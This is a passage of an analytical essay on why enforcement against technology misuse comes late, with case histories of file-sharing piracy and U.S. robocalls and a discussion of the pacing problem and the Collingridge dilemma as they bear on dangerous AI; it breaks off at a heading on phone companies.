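# Why enforcement against the misuse of a technology usually comes late, and whether it could come first for dangerous AI

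## What it means for enforcement to come late, and three explanations

Enforcement lag is the time from the first documented misuse of a technology to sustained enforcement aimed at the misuse as a whole. Misuse here means deliberate use to cause harm. With file-sharing piracy, automated phone calls, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and the sharing of intimate images without consent, enforcement mostly became serious only after the misuse was cheap and common. Scholars disagree about why. The disagreement matters because some artificial intelligence (AI) systems may make possible a kind of misuse whose first case would be a catastrophe, and a government that waited for it to become common would act too late.

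Robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, show that passing a law does not ensure its enforcement. The U.S. *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* recorded that more than 300,000 solicitors were calling over 18 million Americans every day. It prohibits robocalls to homes unless the person called has consented, the call is an emergency or another exemption applies. Between 2015 and 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the act, ordered violators to pay $208.4 million, but the government collected $6,790, less than one dollar in every 30,000. The Wall Street Journal obtained those figures through a records request, and Fox News reported them in *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790*. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) lists $0 collected for 2024.

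Americans meanwhile received between 50 and 55 billion robocalls a year for five years in a row, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, though some of those calls were lawful. The commission has moved faster lately. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reported that it had removed more than 1,400 companies from its database since January 2025. If these removals amount to sustained enforcement, it came more than thirty years after the law.

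### Six dates

The robocall figures involve two different delays. Law lag runs from the first documented misuse to a law that plainly forbids it. Enforcement lag starts at the same moment and usually ends much later. A long delay of either kind doesn't by itself make enforcement late, because a misuse might stay rare and difficult for twenty years while the police slowly learn to deal with it. Enforcement is late if it becomes sustained only after the mass stage begins, when people without special skill or much money can commit the misuse and many do. A case history therefore needs six dates.

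| Date | What counts |
|---|---|
| First documented misuse | The earliest case that somebody recorded |
| First law that plainly forbids it | A statute or rule whose words cover the misuse without a strained reading |
| First enforcement action | A prosecution, fine or lawsuit against a single offender, under any law |
| Mass stage | Unskilled people with little money can do it, and many do |
| Sustained enforcement | Repeated action over years, aimed at the misuse as a whole |
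| First measured fall in misuse | A lasting drop in some count of the misuse itself |

These need not come in order. A prosecutor may stretch an old fraud statute to cover a new scheme years before a legislature names it, and the fall may never come. The starting date is also uncertain, since a misuse can go on for some time before anyone documents it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI that controls machines such as robots, calls this delay observational lag. The paper distinguishes it from the institutional lag that follows and proposes to measure it by how long reports take to arrive. When observational lag is long, counting from the first documented case understates the real delay.

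The last date is harder to determine, because different measures of the same misuse can support opposite claims about whether it has fallen. Complaints to the FCC about falsified caller ID fell by 49 percent between 2021 and 2024, while the number of robocalls stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026) reports that the monthly total for July 2026 was the highest in a year, but the total for the preceding twelve months was the lowest since September 2022.

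### Three explanations and what would count against them

The political economy explanation is that enforcement comes late because the parties who would have to pay for it are better organised than the people it would protect. Enforcement costs money to parties other than the offender, such as phone companies that have to trace calls and websites that have to find and remove pictures. These parties are few and organised. The people whom enforcement would protect are scattered, and each of them usually loses too little to hire a lobbyist. The legal scholar Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete, immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. When President George H. W. Bush signed a bill restricting robocalls, he explained in his *Statement on Signing the Telephone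 Consumer Protection Act* (1991) that his administration had opposed it because it might curtail legitimate business.

If this view is right, we should expect enforcement to be quick when the victims are few, rich and organised, and slow when they are scattered, even if the total harm is the same. If people used a technology to rob large companies and went unpunished for as long as those behind other misuses, that would be evidence against this view. So would quick enforcement on behalf of scattered victims despite an organised industry's objections.

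According to the salience explanation, officials and the public respond to vivid events and hardly at all to forecasts or running totals. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, should produce a jump in laws and prosecutions regardless of the total harm. The FCC's record for 2024 fits this fairly well. There were about 52.8 billion robocalls that year, and the commission imposed only one penalty under the robocall and caller-ID provisions. It fined Steve Kramer $6 million for calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. One case proves little. The explanation would be less plausible if enforcement generally rose steadily with the number of victims, or if famous cases were not followed by new laws or prosecutions.

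The agency capacity explanation is that enforcers lack staff, money, skill, powers or jurisdiction. It predicts that laws will exist but go unenforced. Until 2019, the FCC had to send a warning before it could propose a fine under the main robocall provision, and it had one year to act. Congress then dropped the warning requirement and allowed four years for intentional violations. The commission still refers unpaid penalties to the Justice Department, and its list of these referrals has ten entries, of which the oldest is from August 2018 and the newest is Kramer's. Capacity also shrinks relative to the job as a misuse spreads. When offences multiply and the number of investigators does not, each offender is less likely to be punished, which is known as enforcement swamping. Evidence that an agency received the people and powers it had asked for and still did little would weaken this explanation.

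The three explanations are harder to separate than these predictions suggest. Legislatures set an agency's powers and budget, so the political economy explanation may also account for an agency's lack of capacity. A vivid event may be what persuades the legislature to fund the agency. The order of events is probably the best available test. If enforcement picks up after new powers arrive, with the same victims and no scandal, capacity was an independent constraint. If the agency got those powers only after a scandal, salience may explain at least part of the change.

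Each explanation also implies a different remedy. Hiring more investigators helps if the constraint is capacity, but helps less if opponents of enforcement can block their work. If enforcement depends on salience, a government may not act until it has a harm to point to, which would be too late if the first harm is a catastrophe.

### Is the law just too slow?

The best-known account of late action is the pacing problem, which is separate from these three. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it for ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation." *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds a mechanism called ossification. Before an American agency can issue a rule, it has to complete required analyses, pass internal review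 and satisfy court doctrines, and these requirements have grown over time. The paper concludes that law may be structurally unable to catch up, and that detailed rules fare worse than broad standards such as a duty to take reasonable care.

The pacing problem may well explain much of law lag, but it explains much less about robocalls, where the law already existed. In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that the 1991 act's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-generated voices, a technology its drafters can hardly have had in mind. A defender of the pacing problem could answer that internet telephony and false caller ID let callers outpace the enforcers rather than the statute. That is fair, but it turns the pacing problem into a claim about agency capacity.

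A second example also fits the speed explanation poorly. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) uses the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 to illustrate the pacing problem, since the chatbot spread through schools, law and healthcare faster than institutions could write policies for it. But the paper also mentions that Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT on privacy grounds, one of several responses that came within months. Italy's regulator already had suitable powers, so it did not need to wait for a new statute. The paper also observes that rules often emerge only after significant harm and that regulators often lack the expertise to audit AI systems. Salience and capacity explain these patterns at least as well as speed does.

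Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, tested the underlying assumption that a technology's own features force the law to change. If they did, the same sequence of new device, strained law and reform should appear wherever the technology arrives. Jones looked at the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones across different countries and periods, and found no such pattern. For example, the United States granted a patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer and Canada refused one, although the relevant wording of their patent laws was almost identical. This is good evidence that technology does not dictate the legal response, but weaker evidence that speed is irrelevant, because a country free to choose its response may still choose too slowly.

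The Collingridge dilemma is often mentioned alongside the pacing problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology and, in Collingridge's words, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming." Technology Liberation Front's essay *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), which quotes this line, treats the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats them as two separate difficulties that make each other worse. This seems the better reading, because a legislature that could pass a law overnight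 would have no pacing problem but still wouldn't know in the early years which law to pass.

Parson finds that the dilemma is least severe where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, since regulators can then foresee the harm without understanding the technology. Fraud and extortion are very familiar harms. But Parson also finds control difficult where the damage depends on what people choose to do with a general-purpose tool. Control then has to move from the technology to its users, and monitoring and enforcement become scattered, as the history of firearms suggests. Misuse fits both descriptions, so enforcement is difficult even though the harm is often foreseeable.

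Collingridge did not think the situation was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that people cite the dilemma far more than they read the rest of his work, which is largely about remedies: keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate error, and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched to change. Late control can also succeed. Parson writes, "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first," and the cleanup came afterwards. But Parson adds the condition that nature must be able to survive the interval without a sudden or irreversible collapse. A first-occurrence catastrophe, meaning a misuse that does catastrophic harm the first time, with no earlier cases to learn from, fails that condition by definition.

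Ido Sivan-Sevilla, who works on computer science and public policy, rejects the emphasis on speed altogether. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?* (2026), Sivan-Sevilla attributes the failure to control digital technology to misaligned interests and unequal power. The essay lists six factors:

- Lawmakers write vague rules, which companies then interpret to suit themselves.
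- Outsiders cannot see inside the technology well enough to check compliance.
- Compliance often threatens the way a company makes its money.
- Regulators have less expertise and fewer resources than the firms they regulate.
- Technology companies lobby heavily and help to frame the policy choices.
- Existing arrangements become too costly to abandon.

For example, Britain's data protection authority inspected the digital advertising industry, found violations and hesitated to stop them. The law existed and the regulator knew the facts, so failure to keep up with the technology is a poor explanation for the delay.

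Sivan-Sevilla's list combines the political economy and agency capacity explanations and leaves out salience. Its last item restates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, so the essay keeps more of the older thinking than it seems to. The essay is also mainly about companies whose own business is the problem. In most misuse the offender is someone else, and an intermediary such as a phone carrier may be indifferent or may itself be losing money. The objection still looks right about robocalls, where decades passed with the statute in place. But both the essay and defenders of the pacing problem argue from examples, and either side could find more.

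### What different kinds of evidence can show

Case histories establish the order of the six dates, which can rule out some causes, since a scandal that came after a crackdown did not cause it. But within a single history, the victims, the headlines and the agency's budget often change together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Comparing cases helps separate them. Piracy hurt record and film companies, while robocalls affected nearly everyone with a telephone, and political economy predicts a large difference in how quickly enforcement came. With four cases and three explanations, comparison can more easily cast doubt on an explanation than establish one.

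Historical cases leave open whether a competent and honest enforcer would still choose to wait, given what enforcement costs and how many offenders there are. Researchers can study this question with formal models, but a model can't show that a mechanism was at work in a real agency, only that it is enough to produce the lag. Studies of voters and legislators give more direct evidence about motives, because researchers can measure whether people reward officials for preventing a harm or only for responding to one. Evidence about floods or taxes may carry over imperfectly to the misuse of technology.

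All four misuses are known cases of late enforcement, so they can't show whether organised opponents and underfunded agencies were just as common where control came early. Answering that requires looking at the early cases, which are the hardest to interpret. When biologists began to splice genes in the 1970s, some experts feared a catastrophe. Research paused, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and nothing terrible followed. Parson points out that this record fits good management and luck equally well, since a few quiet decades are weak evidence about a disaster that was always improbable.

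## Case history: music and film piracy

Record companies sued Napster, the first well-known network for swapping music files, in December 1999, six months after it opened. The date comes from *RIAA v. The People*, a 2008 history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the industry's lawsuits. The suit came very quickly compared with enforcement against robocalls. Copying still became common and remained so through the decade of lawsuits that followed, so acting early did not keep the misuse rare.

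| Date | Online copying in the United States |
|---|---|
| First documented misuse | Uncertain: people exchanged files by modem from the late 1970s |
| First law that plainly forbids it | Copyright Act of 1976 (damages); No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 (crime, even without profit) |
| First enforcement action | 1994 prosecution over free software copying, dismissed; December 1999 suit against Napster |
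| Mass stage | 1999–2000, with Napster |
| Sustained enforcement | From December 1999 against networks; from September 2003 against individuals |
| First measured fall in misuse | No lasting fall during the lawsuits; worldwide visits to piracy sites fell in 2024 and 2025 |

The law's lag behind technology explains almost none of the delay in enforcement here. Copyright owners already had the exclusive right to copy and distribute their work, so anyone who posted a song without permission was liable for damages. Criminal law did have a gap, because infringement was a crime only if the infringer had a profit motive. For that reason, a federal judge in 1994 dismissed charges against David LaMacchia, a student who ran a free online exchange of copied software. The No Electronic Theft Act removed the profit requirement in 1997.

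The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) followed in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes it as a compromise between copyright holders, who feared mass copying, and technology companies, who feared lawsuits over what their customers did. The act gave internet companies "safe harbors" from such lawsuits if they met certain conditions, such as having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sites that stored users' files also had to remove infringing material when the copyright holder complained. Both acts were in force before Napster opened.

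### Why the record companies could act quickly

People who receive robocalls mostly depend on the FCC to act, whereas copyright owners can sue directly. Around 2010, just four companies made about 70 percent of music sales, so each lost enough to piracy to justify paying lawyers. They also had a trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), to gather evidence and run the cases. The law allows large awards. A successful plaintiff can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work copied, and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. In the first file-sharing case to reach a jury, Jammie Thomas was ordered to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, though the judge later threw out the verdict.

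The political economy explanation predicts all this for victims who are few, rich and organised. Salience seems to have mattered much less. The companies sued Napster when American music revenue was still about $14.6 billion a year, before it fell to $7.7 billion in 2009. According to the salience explanation, officials and the public hardly ever act on a forecast, but the companies did, apparently because they expected to lose their own money.

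The case also shows how far money can make up for missing legal powers. In August and September 2003 the RIAA sent internet providers more than 1,500 demands for customers' names, under a provision of the DMCA that did not require it to file a lawsuit first. An appeals court ruled in December that the provision did not cover this kind of file sharing. By then the industry had brought a little over 400 suits. A month later the RIAA filed 532 more against unnamed "John Does" and asked the courts to make the providers identify them. The ruling made each case more expensive, but the industry could pay, and the RIAA filed 5,460 suits in 2004, according to EFF.

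### Each shutdown and the design that came next

A file-sharing network has to move files between users and tell users where the files are. Klumpp (2012), in *File Sharing, Network Architecture, and Copyright Enforcement*, observes that lawsuits generally targeted whichever of these functions was more centralised. On Napster, the songs sat on users' own computers, but the company ran the directory. A district court ordered Napster to shut down in 2000. An appeals court then narrowed the order, requiring Napster to block infringing songs when it received notice of them. Napster could not do this for a directory that had reached about 80 million songs, and it closed in July 2001.

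Programmers had already built replacements. OpenNap spread the directory over many small servers run by different people, but the RIAA threatened the operators with lawsuits in 2002 and most quit. Gnutella and FastTrack, both developed in 2000, had no directory servers. Each user's program passed search requests to other users' programs, which left no central operator to sue.

The industry then sued the companies that distributed the programs. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held a distributor of FastTrack software liable because it had actively encouraged infringement, for example by marketing itself to former Napster users. Grokster paid $50 million and closed. LimeWire, a popular Gnutella program, lasted until 2010, when a court ordered its maker to disable it, but people kept using older copies that the company could not switch off remotely.

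FastTrack also came under technical attack from a firm called Overpeer, which flooded it with corrupted files disguised as popular songs. By 2005 the network was close to unusable. Its users moved to Gnutella and to BitTorrent, which checked files more carefully.

BitTorrent, released in 2001, cuts a file into small pieces and fetches them from many users at once. People still needed websites to find the files, so those websites became the next target of enforcement. Swedish police raided the largest, The Pirate Bay, in May 2006. The site was back within days, and the publicity more than doubled its number of registered users. In 2009 a Swedish court convicted four people connected with the site. That year the site stopped running its central tracker, the server that tells users' programs where to find the pieces, because the programs could now get this information from each other.

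Decentralised file-sharing networks were harder to shut down through lawsuits, but they were often worse to use. On Gnutella, search requests multiplied until they took up much of the network's traffic and slowed it badly. So even after enforcement had failed to stop copying, it could still make copying less convenient by pushing people onto these networks.

Megaupload went back to central servers. It was a "cyberlocker", a site where customers stored files and could share links to them, which has many lawful uses. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2013) reports that the site once carried about 4 percent of the world's internet traffic. The U.S. indictment alleged that Megaupload paid people who uploaded popular files and that 90 percent of its registered users had never stored anything there. On January 19, 2012, the Justice Department shut it down and seized its servers. Record and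 film companies needed the state in this case because they cannot bring criminal charges themselves.

### Suing the users

Gnutella and FastTrack had no central operator to sue, so the RIAA sued users, starting with 261 people on September 8, 2003. By 2008 the industry had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people. It chose people who shared songs rather than those who only downloaded them. Sharers were easier to find because investigators could run the same software and note which addresses were offering files.

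Klumpp gives a further reason, using a simple game. Two users each have a song that the other wants. Receiving a song is worth *V*, and sharing one brings the sharer nothing. If the industry sues sharers, sharing has an expected cost *r*, and any *r* above zero makes downloading without sharing each user's best choice. If everyone does this, the network has no songs. Suing downloaders would have to be far more aggressive, because a user would stop downloading only if *r* were greater than *V*.

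BitTorrent defeats this strategy because its software makes people upload pieces of a file while they download it, so downloading without sharing is no longer easy. A user quits only if *r* exceeds *V*.

The lawsuits almost certainly did not deter most file sharers. More than 20 million Americans were still using file-sharing programs six months after the suits began, according to a Pew estimate that EFF reports. If there were 20 million users throughout, the industry sued about one in 670 of them over five years. Most of those it sued settled for $3,000 to $11,000, so the expected cost per user was roughly $4.50 to $16.50, about the price of a CD. This was enforcement swamping, even though the industry had plenty of money.

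The game also assumes that people share only when they lose nothing by it. Klumpp cites a survey in which the people who first put files on BitTorrent either thought they would never be caught or saw sharing as a kind of philanthropy. A few such people can supply the files to everyone else.

File sharing did not shrink after the suits, although Pew's early surveys suggested that it had. The share of American internet users who admitted to downloading music fell from 29 percent in March 2003 to 14 percent at the end of the year, but the suits gave people a reason to lie, as Pew's researchers acknowledged. BigChampagne, a firm that measured the networks directly, found that their traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005, and it counted about 10 million simultaneous users in May 2006. EFF had an interest in showing that the suits had failed, but record labels also bought BigChampagne's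 data. Some of the traffic was lawful, and it might have grown faster without the suits, so the suits may still have had some effect.

In a 2004 survey, 88 percent of children aged 8 to 18 believed that this kind of downloading was illegal, and 56 percent did it anyway, so ignorance of the law was not the main problem either. The RIAA announced in late 2008 that it would stop suing people on a large scale.

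### What enforcement did to sales

Most of the better studies measure legal sales, which are easier to count than illegal copies. The most interesting case is France, which in 2009 adopted a "graduated response" law, known as HADOPI after the agency that ran it. An internet customer caught sharing files got two warnings, and after a third offence a judge could suspend the account for up to a month.

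*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2012) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. Until March 2009, the French trend was statistically indistinguishable from the trend in the other countries. After that, French sales were higher than the other countries' sales would predict, by 22.5 percent for single tracks and 25 percent for albums. The estimated increase was 30 percent for rap and hip hop, which people copied most, though this figure is imprecise. It was 7 percent for a group of rarely copied genres that included classical and jazz.

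Sales, however, began to pull ahead while the French parliament was still debating the bill. The law took effect in October 2009, the first warnings went out in September 2010, and by August 2011 nobody had been punished. The researchers found no additional effect when the warnings started. They credit the publicity, which seems plausible. Because only one country adopted the law, some other change in France in early 2009 could also have contributed, though the pattern across genres makes that less likely. If the researchers are right, the prospect of enforcement changed behaviour before enforcement began. The gain was modest in money, about €9.6 million a year for the four largest labels.

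The Megaupload shutdown allowed a different test, because some countries had used the site much more than others. Just under 2 percent of American internet users visited it or its sister site in December 2011, compared with nearly 17 percent in Spain. Danaher and Smith obtained weekly digital sales and rentals from three film studios for 12 countries. After the shutdown, sales rose more where Megaupload had been more popular, a pattern that did not appear at the same time the next year. They estimate that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the following 18 weeks. They could not tell whether the gain lasted, and their data excluded DVDs and cinema tickets. The study is still good evidence that closing one very large site sends some people to legal sellers, even when other pirate sources remain.

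A third study reaches the opposite conclusion about the American lawsuits. Mitchell, Scott and Brown (2018), in *Did the RIAA's Prosecution of Music Piracy Impact Music Sales?*, analysed monthly U.S. album sales from 1994 to 2014. Each additional news story about RIAA suits was associated with about 3.5 percentage points less growth in album sales that month, while the number of suits made no measurable difference. The researchers think customers resented the industry and bought less.

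This evidence is much weaker than the French study's. The study has no comparison group, and its result depends on only 44 news stories over 21 years. Falling sales may have encouraged the industry to publicise its suits. The study also excludes single tracks, although many buyers were switching from albums to singles at the time.

### How much did copying cost?

The industry's losses are disputed. The best-known paper to find no harm was published in 2007 by the economists Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf. Popular albums are both downloaded and bought more, so comparing downloads with sales would not show whether copying reduced sales. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf needed something that changed the amount of copying without affecting American demand for music, and they used German school holidays. German users supplied about one in six of the files that Americans downloaded, and German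 students had more time to share files when school was out. Using data from late 2002, the economists found that the effect of downloads on U.S. album sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Danaher, Smith and Telang (2014), in *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, praise the idea behind the German school holiday study but side with its critics. The economist Stan Liebowitz objected that German holidays overlap with the Christmas shopping season, so they are connected to American sales. He also argued that the estimated influence of German students was impossibly large, because it implied that American file sharing should have dropped to nothing in the 7 of 17 weeks when no German school was on holiday. Other critics pointed out that the study looks only for effects within the same week. Danaher and colleagues conclude that the large majority of studies find that piracy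 reduces sales.

The critics seem to be right that copying did some harm, but estimates of how much of the fall in music revenue it caused range from about a fifth to all of it. The industry's quick response therefore shows only that its executives believed the threat was serious.

### Internet providers and site blocking

Users, programs and websites proved hard to stop, so the industry turned to internet providers, which every copier has to go through. Music companies sued one of the largest, Cox Communications, in 2018. Over two years Cox had received at least 163,148 notices about infringing customers and had cut off 32 customers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

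On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the verdict. It held that this kind of liability requires a provider to have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that providing a general service while knowing some customers will misuse it is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the DMCA's conditions, since they no longer need its protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling probably also makes it harder to sue AI companies when people use their tools to infringe copyright.

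The other way to reach providers is a law that lets courts order them to block particular websites. By 2012, European courts had ordered providers to block The Pirate Bay. In the United States, the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have allowed blocking, collapsed that year after large protests. Van der Sar, in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*, dates the idea's revival to a January 2025 bill, so the Cox decision did not cause it.

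Members of Congress introduced two competing bills in September 2026. Both would let courts order internet providers, and the services that translate web addresses into the numbers computers use, to block sites. The American Copyright Protection Act would also cover virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user is connecting from, while the DEFEND IP Act exempts them (Van der Sar, *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*). EFF opposes both bills. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, calls blocking a deeply flawed idea that would damage basic internet infrastructure.

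It is unclear how much blocking would add. The Megaupload study suggests that losing a major site makes a difference, but a blocked site still exists, and anyone with an unblocked VPN can reach it. Klumpp pointed out in 2012 that blocking individual websites is useless against a fully decentralised network, and that providers would have to inspect their customers' traffic instead.

### Legal alternatives and current traffic

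Napster appealed to users partly because it was one of the easiest ways to get digital music in 1999, free or paid. Legal services took years to become as convenient. In January 2008 the music industry's international body estimated that 95 percent of music downloads were unauthorised, even though Apple's iTunes store was about to become the largest music retailer in the United States. Subscription streaming later offered a huge catalogue for a flat fee, which removed much of the reason to copy.

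When the television network NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes, researchers were able to test whether legal supply reduces piracy. They compared piracy of NBC's shows with piracy of shows from ABC, CBS and Fox, which were still on sale there. They found that selling programmes on iTunes had greatly reduced piracy without measurably hurting DVD sales, as Danaher and colleagues report in their French study. This evidence concerns downloads, but the same logic should apply to streaming.

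MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) counted 185.6 billion visits to piracy websites worldwide in 2025, down 14.2 percent from 216.3 billion the year before. Television was the largest category. Piracy Monitor's *MUSO says 2024 piracy was down somewhat from 2023, except for publishing* reports MUSO's explanation that music and software piracy fell as legal access improved, whereas television viewers must look for programmes across many services. The figures count visits rather than files copied, and they don't show how much of the decline came from better legal services and how much from enforcement. Still, 185.6 billion visits is misuse on a mass scale, more than 25 years after the first suit against Napster.

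Legal alternatives work against piracy because most people who pirate music and films want something that a company can lawfully sell them. Someone who wants to extort money or humiliate a former partner has no lawful product to buy instead, so legal alternatives are unlikely to work against most other kinds of misuse.

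## Case history: robocalls

People who get robocalls, unlike the record companies, usually can't find out whom to sue. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets people sue over some unwanted calls, but that right is little use against a caller with a false number and no known address. Enforcement has therefore depended mainly on two federal agencies, the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from fraud.

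| Date | Robocalls in the United States |
|---|---|
| First documented misuse | Uncertain, but before the 1991 act |
| First law that plainly forbids it | Telephone Consumer Protection Act, December 1991 |
| First enforcement action | Uncertain; the FTC has sued telemarketers over unwanted calls since 2003 |
| Mass stage | By about 2012, after internet calling made calls very cheap |
| Sustained enforcement | Against phone companies, from 2021 at the earliest; against callers, arguably never |
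| First measured fall in misuse | Complaints fell after 2017; the number of calls fell from spring 2025 |

Congress and the agencies kept adding to the 1991 act. In 2003 the FTC opened the National Do Not Call Registry, where people can list their numbers as off limits to sales calls. People registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days (FTC, 2006), and the list had grown to 258 million by late 2025. Scammers often ignore the registry. The FTC (2010) counted 7.3 million do-not-call complaints between July 2003 and September 2009.

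The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which became law in December 2010, banned sending a false caller ID ("spoofing") with intent to defraud or harm someone. The TRACED Act of December 2019 raised penalties and led the FCC to require phone companies to authenticate caller ID. The largest companies had to comply by June 30, 2021.

### How calls became almost free

About fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and phone companies rounded up to the next full minute. Internet calling brought the wholesale price of reaching an American mobile phone below one cent a minute, according to the FCC. Competing companies also began to bill in six-second steps. A million six-second calls would once have cost at least $250,000 and now cost less than $1,000, so a scam can make money even if almost everyone hangs up.

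Internet calling also made it easy to lie about who was calling. The caller's software can supply the number that appears on the recipient's screen, and for years the companies that carried the call passed that number on without checking it. A scammer abroad could appear to be a neighbour, a bank or the tax office.

Starting a phone company also became easy. Some small internet carriers specialise in bulk short calls and run on rented servers with hardly any staff. Industry investigators found 275 new providers in 2024.

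A few people could now make millions of calls. The telemarketer Adrian Abramovich made more than 96 million spoofed calls in three months, according to Consumer Reports' *Rogues' Gallery of Robocallers*. John Spiller and Jakob Mears, who did business as Rising Eagle, made about a billion in the first four and a half months of 2019. The FTC was already receiving 2.26 million robocall complaints a year by 2012, according to LevittownNow's *FCC, FTC Fined Robocallers More Than $1.5 Billion Since 2004* (2019).

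The most widely used count of calls comes from YouMail, a company that makes a call-blocking app.

| Period | Robocalls to Americans, by YouMail's count |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Nearly 48 billion |
| 2021 | More than 50 billion |
| 2022 and 2023 | Between about 50 and 55 billion each year |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 48.7 billion |

These are estimates, and Hiya, a rival app, counted only 26.3 billion unwanted calls to mobile phones in 2018. YouMail's totals also include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. In Alabama, scams made up about 42 percent of the robocalls residents received in 2021, according to the National Consumer Law Center's report *Scam Robocalls*.

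### From a warning to an unpaid fine

An FCC fine goes through up to five stages:

1. **Citation.** The FCC warns the caller. Since the TRACED Act it can skip this stage in robocall cases.
2. **Notice of apparent liability.** The FCC sets out its evidence and proposes an amount, and the caller can reply. In large cases the staff verify a sample of the calls and base the fine on those.
3. **Forfeiture order.** The FCC confirms the fine or reduces it.
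4. **Referral.** If the caller doesn't pay, the FCC sends the case to the Justice Department, because it has no power to collect the money through the courts itself.
5. **Collection.** The Justice Department decides whether to sue. If it does and wins, it still has to find the money.

The last stage is difficult. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue forfeiture orders without a jury, but only because an order does not by itself oblige anyone to pay. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that the obligation arises after a new trial, in which a jury can consider the whole case afresh.

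The case against Scott Rhodes went further than most. Rhodes made 4,959 spoofed calls between May and December 2018, many of them about white nationalism and aimed at communities in the news. The FCC ordered Rhodes to pay $9.9 million in January 2021 and referred the case in March, and the Justice Department sued in October. A federal court entered judgment for the penalty in March 2024, more than five years after the last call. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes the $9.9 million as recovered, but the FCC's report for 2024 lists no collections, so it is safer to assume that Rhodes had not yet paid.

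The FCC's reports to Congress list six forfeiture orders from 2021 to 2024.

| Order | Conduct | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021, Rhodes | 4,959 spoofed calls | $9.9 million |
| March 2021, Rising Eagle | About a billion spoofed calls | $225 million |
| June 2023, Burkman and Wohl | 1,141 calls to mobile phones about the 2020 election | $5.1 million |
| August 2023, Sumco Panama | Car-warranty scam; 33,333 verified calls | $300 million |
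| September 2023, Dorsher | 20,650 verified calls to toll-free numbers | $116.2 million |
| September 2024, Kramer | Cloned-voice calls to New Hampshire voters | $6 million |

These come to about $662 million. The FCC's reports show that the Justice Department collected nothing in 2022 or the first eleven months of 2023 from the robocall cases that the FCC had referred to it. It collected nothing in 2024 either. The Justice Department actively pursued two of nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. It often can't find the callers, or decides that other cases matter more.

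The FTC has a much better collection record than the FCC, though news stories often mix up the two. For example, *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid* (In Compliance Magazine) attributes $1.5 billion in penalties to the FCC. That was the FTC's total for court judgments and refund claims since 2004, and by 2019 it had collected $121 million of it, or about 8 percent, as Fox News reported. The FCC had collected almost none of its own fines. By January 2026 the FTC had filed 173 lawsuits since the registry opened and collected nearly $400 million.

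One likely reason for the gap is that the FTC can go straight to court and ask a judge to halt an operation immediately. This supports the agency capacity explanation, if capacity includes legal powers, but the gap may also arise because the FTC sued companies with more money. Even the FTC has averaged only about eight lawsuits a year, compared with tens of billions of calls.

The TRACED Act gave the FCC new powers against callers by relaxing the warning requirement and the short deadline. If these had been the main obstacles, fines should have become much more common after 2019. The FCC issued two orders in 2020, two in 2021, none in 2022, three in 2023 and one in 2024, so they probably were not. Congress did not change how fines are collected. A Senate bill, the FCC Legal Enforcement Act, would have let the FCC sue for unpaid fines when the Justice Department did not, but it never became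 law.

### Cutting off the phone companies

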